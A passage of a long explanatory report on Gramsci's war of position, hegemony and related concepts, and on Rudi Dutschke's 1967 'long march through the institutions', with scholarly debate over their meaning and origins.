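# The war of position and the long march through the institutions

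## Why revolution failed in Western Europe, and the concepts Gramsci drew from it

The war of position and the long march through the institutions are names that two generations of the European left gave to a strategy of changing society gradually through its schools, newspapers, unions, churches and public offices. Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), an Italian communist, worked out the first in a Fascist prison in the early 1930s as an alternative to direct assault on the state. The West German student leader Rudi Dutschke popularized the second as a slogan in 1967. Very different movements have since taken up the idea, which began as an attempt to explain why the revolutions that European Marxists expected after the First World War either did not come or did not last.

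### The expected revolution

Before 1914 most Marxists believed that socialism would come first where capitalism was most developed. They expected a large industrial working class, with its own unions and parties, to take power in a country like Germany, while Russia, a peasant country under an autocrat, would first have to go through a long capitalist stage. But in October 1917 the Bolsheviks, Lenin's wing of Russian socialism, took power in Russia. Gramsci, then a 26-year-old journalist in Turin, welcomed this as a revolution against *Capital*, meaning Marx's book. Workers' Liberty's *The life, times and ideas of Antonio Gramsci* (2018) quotes his argument that the book had been more popular with Russia's bourgeoisie than with its workers, because it seemed to prove that Russia must acquire a bourgeoisie and a Western-style civilisation before its workers could think of their own liberation.

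Lenin and his colleagues did not believe that Russia could hold out alone for long. They expected revolutions in the hungry, war-weary countries to the west, above all in Germany, and in 1919 they founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to direct the parties that would lead those revolutions.

For a few months the forecast looked sound. In November 1918 mutinous sailors and striking workers brought down the German monarchy and set up workers' and soldiers' councils across the country. But the Social Democrats, who had the loyalty of most German workers, took over the government, and in December a national congress of the councils voted for parliamentary elections. When part of the Berlin left rose in January 1919, the government put the rising down with the help of the Freikorps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers. Freikorps men murdered the communist leaders Rosa Luxemburg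 and Karl Liebknecht. Troops and Freikorps ended a council republic in Munich that May. Two later communist risings, in central Germany in March 1921 and in Hamburg in October 1923, drew in too few workers and quickly collapsed.

In March 1919, after Hungary's liberal government resigned, communists and social democrats formed a soviet government almost without a fight. It turned much of the peasantry against it by keeping the great estates whole, and it fell after 133 days when the Romanian army advanced on Budapest.

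Italy came closer to revolution than might be expected of a country on the winning side of the war. According to *Gramsci for communists* (Greene, 2015), an openly partisan account by a communist writer, the cost-of-living index rose from 100 in 1913 to 624 in 1920. In April 1920 a general strike spread from Turin across Piedmont and drew in half a million industrial and agricultural workers, but it failed. In August and September workers occupied their factories, ran them through elected councils and posted Red Guards at the gates. The leaders of the Italian Socialist Party, who had talked of revolution for two years, left the decision on whether to attempt one to the national council of the allied union federation, which voted against it by 591,245 to 409,569. The workers handed back the factories in return for higher pay, holiday pay, a promise of no lay-offs and acceptance in principle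 of workers' control, but most of these gains were lost within a year. Through 1921 and 1922 Fascist squads burned union offices and attacked workers and peasants across northern Italy. In October 1922 the King invited Mussolini to form a government, with the support of conservative politicians frightened by the disorder.

Greene blames the socialist leaders, who stirred up a revolutionary mood and then counselled patience. Gramsci thought much the same at the time. The union vote gives the charge some support, since two in five of the delegates' votes were for revolution even without a lead from the party. But it also weakens the charge slightly, since three in five were against revolution even in the middle of the occupations.

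### Gramsci's path to the notebooks

Gramsci came to Turin from Sardinia in 1911 on a scholarship for poor students. His father had gone to prison when Gramsci was a boy, the family had lived in dire poverty, and a disease of the spine had left him hunchbacked and in poor health for life. He studied linguistics, joined the Socialist Party in 1913 and left the university in 1915 for journalism. Turin was then the centre of Italy's most advanced industry. According to the introduction to *Selections from the Prison Notebooks of Antonio Gramsci* (1971), edited and translated by Quintin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith, the car maker Fiat grew from 4,000 workers in 1913 to 20,000 in 1918.

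In 1919 Gramsci and some friends founded a review, *L'Ordine Nuovo* ("The New Order"), which became the main voice of the factory councils. Car plants in Turin already had small internal committees that handled grievances, and management tolerated them to some extent. Gramsci wanted every worker to have a vote for these committees, and the committees to take over the useful part of the manager's job. He expected a new state to then grow up inside the factories while parliament withered. The defeats of 1920 ended his faith in that plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he concluded that the factory occupations had lacked political leadership, and in January 1921 he joined the minority that left the Socialists to found the Communist Party of Italy. The new party was small and rigidly disciplined, and Amadeo Bordiga led it.

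From the middle of 1922, Gramsci spent about two years in Moscow and Vienna on Comintern and party business. He came to think that Bordiga's purism cut the party off from the masses, and took over as general secretary in August 1924. In 1926 he set out the idea from which the prison writings start. In the advanced capitalist countries, he wrote, the ruling class has "political and organizational reserves" that its Russian counterpart had lacked. An economic crisis therefore did not lead straight to a political one, because the regime could always find other forces to support it. In countries such as Italy, these reserves consisted largely of the middle classes, who used their influence over workers and peasants to steer them away from revolution. His essay on the Italian South, written just before his arrest, gives the example of the philosopher Benedetto Croce, who lent liberalism his enormous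 prestige and so helped to keep radical southern intellectuals from joining forces with the peasants.

The remark fits Germany well, where the reserve was a socialist party that had the workers' votes and chose parliament over the councils. It fits Hungary much less well, because a foreign army was decisive there. Gramsci never withdrew his complaint about bad leadership, but the remark added a reason why a better-led party using the Russian method might still have lost.

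Police arrested Gramsci on 8 November 1926, despite his parliamentary immunity. At his trial in 1928, the prosecutor asked the court to stop his brain from working for twenty years, and the judges sentenced him to slightly more than twenty years in prison. The authorities later cut the sentence to twelve years and moved him to a clinic. He died in April 1937, days after his sentence ended.

Gramsci dated the first notebook 8 February 1929 and had more or less stopped writing by 1935. His sister-in-law Tatiana Schucht saved the thirty-three notebooks, 2,848 handwritten pages according to Hoare, and had them smuggled to Moscow. Many of the entries are isolated jottings, and others exist in two drafts. Prison officials read everything, so Gramsci wrote "social group" where he often meant class, called Lenin "Ilich", and called Marxism "the philosophy of praxis". He never prepared any of it for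 print, and in a note ostensibly about Marx he warned readers against confusing an author's unfinished work with what the author had chosen to publish. The first Italian edition, published between 1948 and 1951, arranged the notes by theme, and its selective editing played down his conflict with Stalin. With so much open to interpretation, later users of his ideas have disagreed honestly about what he meant and have also read him in ways that suited them.

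### The vocabulary

The central term is **hegemony**. Russian Marxists had used the word for the working class's leadership of its allies, and nineteenth-century Italian writers had used it for the slow building of popular consent to their new national state. Gramsci combined the two senses. In his notebooks, hegemony is rule that rests mainly on consent, which a class wins through intellectual and moral leadership, with force in reserve. An everyday example would be a shop assistant who assumes that whatever is good for the town's big employer is good for the town, and votes accordingly without being threatened. In Gramsci's account, she consents partly because of the prestige that the employer's class enjoys from its place in the economy. That class also gives up some of its immediate interests to keep other groups on its side.

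Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, argues that hegemony has material roots and is underpinned by coercion. He calls the common reading, which considers only consent, an essentially liberal misreading that reduces power to the control of ideas. Gramsci's text supports him. In *The Intellectuals*, an essay from the notebooks first published in 1949, Gramsci describes consent and then the state's coercive apparatus, which he says stands ready for the whole of society in anticipation of the moments when consent fails.

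The same essay places consent in civil society and coercion in political society. **Civil society** consists of the bodies commonly called private, such as churches, newspapers, parties, unions and associations, through which consent forms. **Political society** is the coercive part of the state: government, courts, police and army. Workers' Liberty, a British Trotskyist group, points out in its polemical but fairly careful glossary of Gramsci that he was mostly interested in how consent to the existing order spreads downward. Readers today will probably associate "civil society" with charities and pressure groups that carry citizens' concerns up to the government.

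Sometimes Gramsci uses "state" for political society alone. At other times he uses it for the whole arrangement, which he calls the integral state and puts into a formula:

State = political society + civil society

He glosses this as hegemony with an armour of coercion. He warned that the two parts joined by the plus sign are separate only as a matter of method, and that in actual history they form a single thing. The state pays a village schoolteacher, for example, and the law compels her pupils to attend, but she spends her days teaching a way of life. Guzzone (2025), in *Ethical or Cultural State*, connects the formula with this educative work, which Gramsci thought the state in the narrow sense carried on together with many nominally private initiatives. Between force and consent Gramsci placed corruption and fraud, which meant buying an opponent's leaders to spread confusion in the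 ranks, as a resort for times when consent is hard to win and force is too risky.

Under this formula, a revolutionary party that captures the ministries and barracks controls only one of the two terms, and the other can go on producing loyalty to the old order.

Gramsci locates that loyalty in what he calls **common sense**, the beliefs that people absorb unexamined from religion, folklore and habit, and tend to treat as eternal truths. The term does not mean sound judgement, as it does in English. One such belief is that there have always been rich and poor. These beliefs encourage resignation, but they are inconsistent, and people often act against them. A man who says that nothing ever changes may still go on strike. Common sense also has a healthy core of practical realism, which Gramsci calls good sense. He wanted socialists to start from that core and make it more coherent, because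 a philosophy that people received ready-made from above would not take hold in everyday life.

Gramsci called the people who do such work intellectuals, a term he used broadly. He argued that everyone thinks, but not everyone has the social function of an intellectual, which is to organise, educate and give a group an awareness of itself. By that definition, managers, technicians and civil servants are intellectuals, and so is every member of a political party, though he admitted that this last claim invites mockery.

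**Organic intellectuals** emerge with a particular class and put its outlook into general terms. The industrialist brings with him the engineer, the economist and the commercial lawyer. Among workers, the clearest example is the machinist who becomes a union organiser. **Traditional intellectuals** belong to professions older than the rising class and think of themselves as independent of any class. Gramsci's standard example is the village priest. He noted that peasants both respected and resented such men, and that a peasant family always hoped to make a priest of at least one son. The independence traditional intellectuals claim is partly an illusion. The clergy were once bound to the landed aristocracy as closely as the engineer is to the factory owner, and they kept their sense of standing above the classes after that tie ended.

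Two observations in the essay are important for understanding how later movements used it. The first is that a group rising to power has to win over the traditional intellectuals, and does so faster and more effectively the more organic intellectuals it produces. The second is that a class can supply many intellectuals without benefiting from it. Many priests and lawyers came from peasant families, yet on Gramsci's account the peasantry had no organic intellectuals. He expected a political party to prevent this by joining traditional and organic intellectuals to the class it represented.

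This report compares four users of the idea. Gramsci wanted to prepare a communist revolution. The New Left, the student and protest movements of the 1960s, took up Dutschke's slogan in countries where no revolution was in sight. Parts of the right have adopted the idea as a method and also accuse the left of using it. The AI safety field, a network of researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, mostly does not mention Gramsci, but it helps people who share its concerns get jobs at AI companies, in governments and at universities. The four have very different aims, but all face the question of whether a movement can change a society by first changing the people and ideas inside its institutions.

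## Gramsci's war of position

Gramsci's notes on the war of position fill only a few pages of the notebooks. He drafted the first of them in late 1930, when the Comintern believed that capitalism had entered its final crisis and wanted its member parties to attack. David Forgacs writes in *The Antonio Gramsci reader* (2000) that this policy suited Italy poorly, where the Communist Party was down to about 4,000 members. The party's surviving leaders adopted it anyway and expelled three members of their Political Bureau who opposed it. Gramsci opposed it too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy other communist prisoners ostracised him for it. The notes are partly his side of this dispute among revolutionaries over how to bring about a revolution.

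### The analogy with the trenches

Gramsci called it "out and out historical mysticism" to believe that an economic crisis could, in a flash, breach the enemy's defences, make him lose faith in himself, and organise the attackers, giving them officers and a common goal. He found this belief in Rosa Luxemburg's pamphlet on the Russian strikes of 1905, which, as he read it, treated a crisis as a kind of field artillery. He thought the pamphlet one of the most significant attempts to apply the war of manoeuvre to politics, but he also thought that Luxemburg had overlooked how much organisation lay behind the events of 1905.

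His reply draws on the First World War. In the autumn of 1914 the armies in France dug in, and for more than three years the front hardly moved. A Russian general, Pyotr Krasnov, later claimed in a novel that Russia's allies had forced trench warfare on the Russian army to keep it from winning. Gramsci called this silly, since the Russians had tried sudden attacks against the Austrians and in East Prussia, and had won brilliant but brief successes. He argued that an army cannot choose its form of war unless it starts with crushing superiority, and that generals who refused to accept this lost enormous numbers of men.

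Trench warfare was mostly a result of industry. Machine-guns and quick-firing artillery let a defender concentrate great firepower on one spot, and abundant supplies let him quickly replace losses from an enemy breakthrough. The huge conscript armies also contained men of very uneven quality, who could fight only as a mass. Gramsci therefore counted the whole organisational and industrial system behind the army as part of the war of position.

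In such a war, an attacker's guns could seem to have destroyed the enemy's defences when they had broken only the outer line. The best-known example is the Somme in July 1916. British artillery fired for a week, but German machine-gunners sat out the bombardment in deep dugouts and then fired on the British infantry as it walked forward. The British army suffered about 57,000 casualties on the first day.

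Gramsci compared an economic crisis to an artillery bombardment. It can ruin businesses and discredit a government, but it cannot organise the opposition overnight, still less make it willing to fight. The defenders hold their positions even among the ruins and keep their faith in their future. Gramsci granted that a crisis changes some things, but he denied that it would give the attackers the sudden, final advance they had counted on. He called their error "political Cadornism", after Luigi Cadorna, the Italian commander who ordered one frontal assault after another until the front collapsed at Caporetto in 1917.

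The military half of this analogy now looks weak. Daniel Egan argues in *The Dialectic of Position and Maneuver* (2017) that Gramsci misjudged how modern warfare was changing. In *Gramsci versus Eurocommunism* (1977), Chris Harman, a leading member of the British Socialist Workers Party, gives the example of the German tanks that bypassed the Maginot Line, France's chain of frontier forts, in 1940. He thought the spontaneous mass uprising, such as the one that surprised even Lenin in February 1917, was the political equivalent of the tank. Gramsci's political claim can survive the objection, because it rests on what crises do and fail to do for organisations. But the objection does count against treating the war of position as a permanent law. Gramsci had presented it as something that a particular balance of forces imposes.

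### Russia and the West

The most famous lines in the notebooks explain why the October Revolution could not serve as a model. In the East ("In Russia" in the older English translation), Gramsci wrote, "the state was everything, civil society was primordial and gelatinous". In the West, he wrote, the state was only an outer ditch with a powerful system of fortresses and earthworks behind it, and this structure became visible when the state trembled. In Germany in 1918, for example, the Kaiser's government fell within days, but the Social Democratic Party, the unions, the churches and the newspapers survived.

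Gramsci thought the West had built most of these defences since 1870. Before then there were no mass parties or great unions, the state apparatus was fairly rudimentary, and one city, such as Paris, might hold nearly all political power. Colonial expansion and the growth of states and associations changed that. He exempted colonies and what he called backward countries, where the older methods still applied. He insisted that the defences differed from one Western state to the next, so revolutionaries needed an accurate reconnaissance of each. Forgacs adds that Italy, with its semi-feudal farming, young parliamentary tradition and powerful priesthood, had features of both East and West.

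Gramsci found an earlier version of the contrast in Leon Trotsky's speech to the Comintern's Fourth Congress in 1922. Trotsky compared the two fronts and said that in Russia the old regime fell at once and the great struggles came afterwards, while in the West the struggles would come first. On this view, revolutionaries in both places must overcome the resistance of civil society, and only the order differs. Gramsci thought the comparison brilliant but complained that it contained no practical directions. In another note he accepted that a group which takes power without a long independent cultural development has to build a civil society afterwards, through the state. He called a period of "statolatry", or state worship, necessary for such groups, provided that nobody came to regard it as permanent.

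Harman objects that the contrast misrepresents Russia, where revolutionaries also needed long preparation. Direct attacks on the Tsars had failed there too, first when the Decembrist officers rebelled in the 1820s and again when the Populists assassinated Alexander II in 1881 and the autocracy survived. Russian Marxists then spent about ten years in discussion circles and another ten on agitation before they had a mass party in 1905, and a further twelve recovering from that year's defeat. This is a good objection to the idea that the Bolsheviks simply attacked without preparation, but it leaves most of Gramsci's contrast intact, because Harman is describing how a party was built. Russian revolutionaries did not first have to win their followers' loyalty away from rival mass parties, a free press and an elected parliament.

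### What the strategy requires

Forgacs points out that in the notes, civil society is where the ruling class organises consent, but also where its opponents can find allies and build their strength. Gramsci thought these opponents needed a mass party to do so, which he called the **modern Prince**.

The name comes from Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Gramsci read the book as giving a scattered people a picture of its own collective will as one imagined ruler. The French writer Georges Sorel had wanted the general strike to work in the same way, as a "myth" that rouses people to action. Gramsci objected that a strike is purely negative, and that a will formed only to destroy would break up afterwards into countless individual wills. He also ruled out a real prince. He thought one leader could embody a people's will in an emergency, when fear and fanaticism silence criticism, but that such leadership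 was better suited to rescuing an existing order than to founding a new one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this party as having ordinary members, a highly disciplined leadership, and an intermediate group to keep the two in contact. Members could debate a decision until the party made it, and then had to obey. Gramsci worried that if members thought of the organisation as something apart from themselves, each would wait for it to act and nobody would. He wanted their active consent, even if this caused some tumult, and compared the process to an orchestra's rehearsal, which sounds dreadful but is necessary for the orchestra to learn to play as one instrument.

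In a much less attractive part of the note on the modern Prince, Gramsci writes that as the party grows, people come to judge every act as virtuous or wicked according to whether it helps or harms the party, which takes the place of God or the moral law in their minds. Some later readers have found the basis of a radical democracy in Gramsci. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls his conception "not a particularly liberal" one, which seems, if anything, too mild.

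Much of the party's work concerns intellectuals. It has to train organic intellectuals among the workers, as Gramsci believed *L'Ordine Nuovo* had begun to do in Turin, and to win over traditional ones. He thought that intellectuals begin to waver when peasants rise of their own accord, and that when a group of intellectuals adopts policies that favour the peasants, it draws more and more peasants along. Because peasants live far apart and are hard to organise, he thought it best to start with the intellectuals. He did not rely on their idealism alone. He thought that in nineteenth-century Italy, the prospect of jobs in a new government would also have attracted them strongly.

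The intellectuals then have to rework popular common sense. Gramsci's models for this were the Catholic Church, which had kept its educated and its simple members within one faith, and the Protestant Reformation. He expected most people to hold the new philosophy as a faith too. But he did not think preaching would be enough. He asked whether the poor could advance culturally unless their economic position changed first, and concluded that a programme of economic reform is the concrete form that every moral reform takes.

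The resulting alliance is a **historical bloc**, Gramsci's term for distinct classes and groups joined politically and culturally under one form of hegemony. He argued that popular beliefs lag behind economic change, so people may keep following leaders whose policies no longer serve them, and only a deliberate political effort will detach them. One group can bring another into such an alliance by force or by compromise, but force is of little use when the group needs the other's enthusiasm. The leading class therefore has to give up some of its immediate interests. Harman gives the example of workers in northern Italy, whose reformist leaders had sought concessions for them by accepting the poverty of the South. Under Gramsci's strategy, the workers would have to break with that bargain and offer the southern peasants land. The leading class would still keep its decisive role in the economy,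 because Gramsci thought that hegemony must have an economic basis.

Gramsci's strategy leaves room for direct attack. He noted that military experts had kept manoeuvre but reduced it from a strategic to a tactical role, much like the one siege warfare used to have. In politics too, manoeuvre becomes "partial". In one note he refers to the point at which the war of position "once again becomes a war of manoeuvre", and Harman reports that in prison conversations Gramsci still described armed insurrection as the decisive moment of the struggle. Yet Gramsci wrote elsewhere that in politics a war of position, once won, is "decisive definitively", which would leave an insurrection little to decide. He does not explain how or when one kind of war turns into the other. Under prison censorship, he could hardly have written openly about an armed rising.

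Gramsci was franker about the hardship of a war of position, which he wrote demands "enormous sacrifices by infinite masses of people" as well as exceptional patience and inventiveness. The siege is mutual, since the ruler also has to muster all his resources. Gramsci expected a more interventionist government that would take the offensive against its opponents and impose controls of every kind. Harman reads this passage as half an apology for Stalin's Russia, though he notes that Gramsci follows it with a warning from Marx that a long siege demoralises the besieged. The wording is ambiguous, but Gramsci speaks of reinforcing the positions of "the dominant group", which describes a capitalist state under pressure at least as well as it does the Soviet one.

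### Passive revolution and trasformismo

Gramsci's most detailed study of a successful slow strategy is of the Risorgimento, the movement that unified Italy in 1860–61. The winners were the Moderates, liberals and conservatives who wanted a monarchy and were led by Cavour, the prime minister of Piedmont. Their rivals in the Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi wanted a democratic republic. Piedmont annexed the rest of the peninsula, and the new kingdom gave the vote to a small part of its people.

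According to Gramsci, the Moderates led before they governed. He distinguished domination, which a group exercises over its enemies, from intellectual and moral leadership, which it exercises over its allies, and he held that a group must lead before it can win governmental power. Many of the Moderates were landowners, estate managers or businessmen, as well as the thinkers and organisers of their class. They attracted Italy's other intellectuals one at a time, without any party programme.

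The Action Party had no class behind it. It could have won the peasantry's support only by proposing land reform, which it hesitated to do, partly because it feared a terror like the one in France in 1793. Some of its leaders, including Garibaldi, deferred personally to the Moderates. King Victor Emmanuel II supposedly said that he had the Action Party in his pocket, and Gramsci thought that in practice he was right.

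Gramsci contrasts the Action Party with the Jacobins, the radicals who governed France in 1793–94. The Jacobins drove the French middle class forward "with kicks in the backside", he wrote, and their land policy bound the countryside to Paris. But when they refused workers the right to organise and capped their wages, they lost the support of the Paris crowds and fell.

In the 1950s the Italian historian Rosario Romeo disputed that economic conditions would have allowed Italy's middle class to lead a peasant revolution of this kind. Gramsci had partly anticipated this objection. He attributed the absence of an Italian Jacobin party to the relative weakness of the middle class and to the conservative climate in Europe after 1815, and he conceded that the Risorgimento could perhaps have been only somewhat more democratic than it was. But he maintained that the Action Party could always have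 appealed to the peasants, a claim that is hard to prove or disprove because the party never did so.

After unification the Moderates' method became a system of government. **Trasformismo** was the parliamentary practice of building majorities by bringing opponents into the ruling group, and Gramsci extended the word to the whole of Italian political life since 1848. Francesco Crispi, who had sailed to Sicily with Garibaldi in 1860 as a republican, went over to the monarchy and later became one of its most authoritarian prime ministers. According to Gramsci, absorbing an enemy's leaders amounts to "their decapitation" and annihilates their side, often for a very long time. The method worked easily in Italy because the parties had shallow roots and little doctrine, and depended on a few indispensable people, so a government only had to win those people over.

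Gramsci called the larger pattern **passive revolution**, a phrase he took from the Neapolitan writer Vincenzo Cuoco and used in a slightly different sense. In a passive revolution, the ruling groups meet the demands of a revolution gradually and legally, without letting the mass of people gain political experience. His main case was Europe after Napoleon. He argued that between 1815 and 1870 governments granted much of what the French had fought for, while the old landed classes kept their position and avoided land reform.

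He then asked whether passive revolution and war of position might be the same thing, at least for a whole period of history, but did not settle the question. It matters for a movement that adopts the slow strategy, because its patience may serve the other side. Gramsci's partial answer was that passive revolution is a way of interpreting events, and he warned against adopting it as a programme. He said the concept presupposes "a vigorous antithesis" that develops its own potential without compromise. By that standard, the Action Party failed because it never became a force independent of the Moderates, with its own demands and followers.

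Harman objects to such examples for a different reason. He argues that capitalists could grow rich inside feudal society and buy up printing presses and universities long before they governed, but that workers own too little under capitalism to do the same and will control those institutions only after they have taken power. This objection damages any plan to copy the Moderates closely, but Harman overstates it, since by his own account German workers built up hundreds of newspapers and a large network of clubs and co-operatives before 1914.

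Gramsci also applied the terms to the regime that had imprisoned him. He wrote that the war of movement ran from March 1917 to March 1921 and was followed by a war of position, which fascism represented in practice for Italy and as an ideology for Europe. He had in mind Mussolini's corporative organisation of the economy, which introduced more planning while leaving private profit alone. He cared less about whether the scheme would work than about the hope it created among small proprietors and other lower-middle-class Italians, which strengthened the ruling classes' hold.

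Workers' Liberty infers from this passage that it is wrong to read the notebooks as a study of parliamentary democracies in contrast to authoritarian states. The passage also adds to a confusion over dates that Harman noticed. Gramsci puts the change to a war of position after 1870 in one note and after 1921 in another. This passage describes an earlier war of position, from 1815 to 1870. He uses the phrase both for a strategy that revolutionaries should adopt and for periods in which their enemies have the upper hand.

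### The argument over hegemony and force

In the 1970s the large communist parties of Italy, France and Spain were trying to enter government through elections, a strategy known as Eurocommunism, and its supporters cited Gramsci as an authority. Perry Anderson, a British Marxist historian and the editor of *New Left Review*, responded with a close reading of Gramsci's notebooks in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976). He argued that Gramsci gives incompatible accounts of where hegemony is located and underrates the state's coercive power.

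Gramsci's account of the state, civil society and hegemony shifts between notes. In the note on East and West, he treats the state and civil society as separate and locates the strength of a Western regime in civil society. In a note on French politics, he describes the normal exercise of hegemony under a parliament as a combination of force and consent, so hegemony includes some force and operates through the state as well. In his formula for the integral state, civil society is part of the state, and elsewhere he writes that it "is the state itself".

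These differences affect the strategy. In the image of the ditch, the state is in front and civil society is the stronger line behind it, so a movement that has won the schools, the unions and the newspapers has nearly finished its work. In Gramsci's other image, hegemony with an armour of coercion, the army is the last line of defence, and the same movement is about to face it. The Berlin rising of January 1919 came up against both defences, first the Social Democrats' hold on the workers and then the Freikorps.

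The fullest reply to Anderson's essay is Peter Thomas's *The Gramscian Moment* (2009), which discusses it for much of the first half. One answer to the charge of inconsistency starts from the integral state. *Gramsci and the political*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, treats civil and political society as parts of one whole that can be separated only in analysis. On this reading, political society includes the work of organising and coordinating people throughout society, and it penetrates and subordinates civil society. It would then be a mistake to ask which of the two contains hegemony, or to hope, as the Eurocommunists did, to deprive the state of its supports by first winning civil society "outside the state".

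This makes Gramsci more consistent, and it agrees with his own warning about the formula. It is less convincing about force. However closely schools and barracks are connected, only soldiers can put down a rising, and a strategist needs to know what they will do when ordered to. A reviewer for Workers' Liberty (2019) read Thomas's chapters more than once and still doubted that he had shown more than minor errors in Anderson's essay. The reviewer preferred the later part of the book, where Thomas argues that by hegemony Gramsci simply meant the political leadership of the working class.

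Harman shared some of Anderson's doubts about the metaphor, but he mainly criticised how reformists used it. He pointed out that a war of position is still a war. Gramsci had compared reformists who gave way to the Fascists to the beaver in the fable that bites off its own testicles to satisfy the hunters. The idea was also not much of a break with Lenin, since Gramsci identified it with the united front, the Comintern's policy from 1921 of joint action with socialist parties to win over their members. The battle for hegemony had to start from workers' economic struggles and offer the peasants land, so it was never purely a battle of ideas. Above all, Harman found nothing in the notebooks to suggest that hegemony could by itself settle who controls the state.

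Harman is more convincing about what Gramsci meant. Gramsci's remarks about the return of manoeuvre and about insurrection are hard to explain away, and Forgacs, a much less partisan reader, agrees that Gramsci changed the form of the revolution without giving it up. But this does not mean that a war of position has to end in revolution. Harman's main example, the German Social Democratic Party, fought such a war and never attacked. When war broke out in 1914, the party's effort to keep the positions it had built up led it to cooperate with the government.

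Harman also thought that the fortresses had crumbled since Gramsci's day. Churches, parties and local associations had shrunk, television now reached people directly, and only workplace unions had grown stronger. He concluded that the ruling class would have few defences left once workers began to move. He was right about the decline. Workers' Liberty reports that the British Conservative Party had 2.8 million members in 1953 and perhaps 150,000 under David Cameron. But union membership, it adds, has mostly fallen too since the early 1980s. The labour movement therefore weakened along with the institutions that protected the ruling class, and the uprising Harman expected did not come.

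In *War of maneuver and war of position* (2024), Egan argues that readers have turned the metaphor into a choice between two fixed options, when Gramsci meant it to express how coercion and consent work together in the power of a ruling class. He says a long, broad struggle may well be the right strategy in rich capitalist countries, but only if those who pursue it take the concerns of the war of manoeuvre into account throughout.

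## Dutschke, Marcuse and the long march through the institutions

In Rudi Dutschke's first description of the long march through the institutions, radicals would spend decades spreading political awareness through universities, schools and factories. They would also break rules and confront the police from the first day.

### West Berlin in 1967

On 2 June 1967 a policeman in West Berlin shot dead Benno Ohnesorg, a 26-year-old student, at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran's visit. Dutschke, then 27, had come from East Germany shortly before the Wall went up and was studying sociology. He was the best-known speaker of the Socialist German Students' Union (SDS), which had once been the student organisation of the Social Democrats. Since December 1966 the Social Democrats had governed with the Christian Democrats in a Grand Coalition, which left a small liberal party as the only opposition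 in parliament. The students and their allies called themselves the extra-parliamentary opposition.

Many of them blamed Ohnesorg's death on the conservative press, above all on Axel Springer, the owner of the tabloid *Bild*. In July Dutschke told the news magazine *Der Spiegel* that the state should expropriate Springer. In the same interview, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images as *Rudi Dutschke fordert die Enteignung des Springer-Verlags* (1967), he called demonstrations only a first stage in making people politically conscious. He estimated that the whole anti-authoritarian camp numbered a few thousand students, and he wanted many more people to join.

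Daniel Frost, writing in the British left-wing magazine Red Pepper, traces the first record of the slogan to a conversation in 1967. By December of that year, *Der Spiegel* had printed an article headed "Der lange Marsch" ("The Long March"). *Die politische Konzeption des Sozialistischen Deutschen Studentenbundes* (1968), an early analysis of the SDS, lists the article among its sources.

The term "long march" refers to the retreat of the Chinese Red Army. In October 1934 the communists broke out of an encirclement in Jiangxi, in the south-east, and a year later they reached Shaanxi, in the north, after a march of perhaps 9,000 kilometres. According to Buden's *To Make the Long March Short*, about 100,000 soldiers of the First Front Army set out and fewer than 7,000 arrived. In *Die West-68er und ihr „Marsch durch die Institutionen“*, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is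 close to the Christian Democrats, Van Hüllen stresses that the march was a partly disastrous retreat and doubts that the West German left ever planned a march of its own.

In 1935 Mao called the march a manifesto, a propaganda force and a "seeding-machine", because it had brought the communists' message to some 200 million people in eleven provinces. This helps explain Dutschke's choice, since he also wanted to make converts on the way. But Buden points out that "long" changed its meaning in translation. The Chinese march covered an enormous distance in one year, while Dutschke's would stay inside one society and take a very long time.

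### The attribution to Gramsci

Buden says that the slogan is not Gramsci's, although many people believe it is, and considers the long march and the war of position essentially the same strategy. Whether Gramsci inspired the slogan is harder to settle. Frost found no entry for him in the index of either Dutschke's published diaries or the biography of Dutschke by his wife. György Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist philosopher, has 25 entries, Che Guevara 15 and Mao 10.

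An index lists names that a compiler picked from what an author chose to write down. It is decent evidence of whom Dutschke often thought and talked about, and if Gramsci had given him his main strategic idea, Gramsci's name would probably appear at least once in two books about Dutschke's life. But an index cannot show what Dutschke read without recording it, or what he picked up from friends who had read more. Frost himself notes that translations from the prison notebooks were available in German earlier than in English.

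Dutschke's own writing is a better test of whether he drew on Gramsci. His essay *Die Widersprüche des Spätkapitalismus* ("The Contradictions of Late Capitalism") opens with a long historical part on why the revolutions in Central Europe failed after the First World War, the question from which Gramsci had also started. Dutschke discusses Lenin, Luxemburg, Lukács and several others there, but never mentions Gramsci. He once uses the phrase "philosophy of praxis", Gramsci's name for Marxism, but the Italian Marxist Antonio Labriola had already used it in the 1890s, so it is little evidence of Gramsci's influence.

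The essay also shows where Dutschke could have found his idea without Gramsci. He quotes the Dutch communist Anton Pannekoek, who predicted in 1920 that it would take decades to overcome the paralysing influence of bourgeois culture on workers in the old capitalist countries. Dutschke took this as a first hint that these countries needed a long cultural revolution before anyone could revolutionise society as a whole. From Lukács's articles of 1921 he took the view that a crisis would not by itself shake workers out of their lethargy. In Dutschke's summary, the party had to do this through "enlightenment and actions", almost exactly how he later described the long march.

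Lukács then belonged to the left wing of the Comintern, which wanted communist parties to attack even before most workers supported them. Lenin opposed this approach, and the failed rising in central Germany in March 1921, which Dutschke calls utterly amateurish, discredited it. The Comintern turned instead to the united front, the policy that Gramsci later identified with the war of position. Dutschke's formula and Gramsci's therefore go back to opposite sides of the argument of 1921, with Dutschke's on the losing side. The two strategies are alike mainly because both men were trying to explain the same defeat. Frost seems right to conclude that Dutschke's idea invites comparison with Gramsci's but did not depend on it.

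### Enlightenment and direct action

Dutschke gave the reasoning behind the long march, but did not use the slogan, in a speech to an SDS conference on 5 September 1967. He wrote the speech with Hans-Jürgen Krahl, a student of the philosopher Theodor Adorno in Frankfurt. The speech, *Refusal Requires a Guerilla Mentality*, starts with the economy. West Germany's post-war reconstruction was over, growth was slowing, and the state was intervening more and more in production. Dutschke and Krahl thought that such a crisis might have driven workers to organise under an older kind of capitalism. But in their view, the state, the law and other institutions now formed "a gigantic system of manipulation". People saw the world only in the terms this system had taught them and could no longer become outraged on their own.

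If that was true, lectures and leaflets would not be enough, because people would interpret them in the same terms. Dutschke and Krahl expected more from what they called "agitation in actions". A small group openly breaks a rule, and the authorities respond with force. Participants and onlookers then physically experience a power they had taken for the normal order of things. Some of them join, and the new minority can do the same elsewhere. The activist would use the university as a base for organising "the struggle over the dining hall and the struggle over state power".

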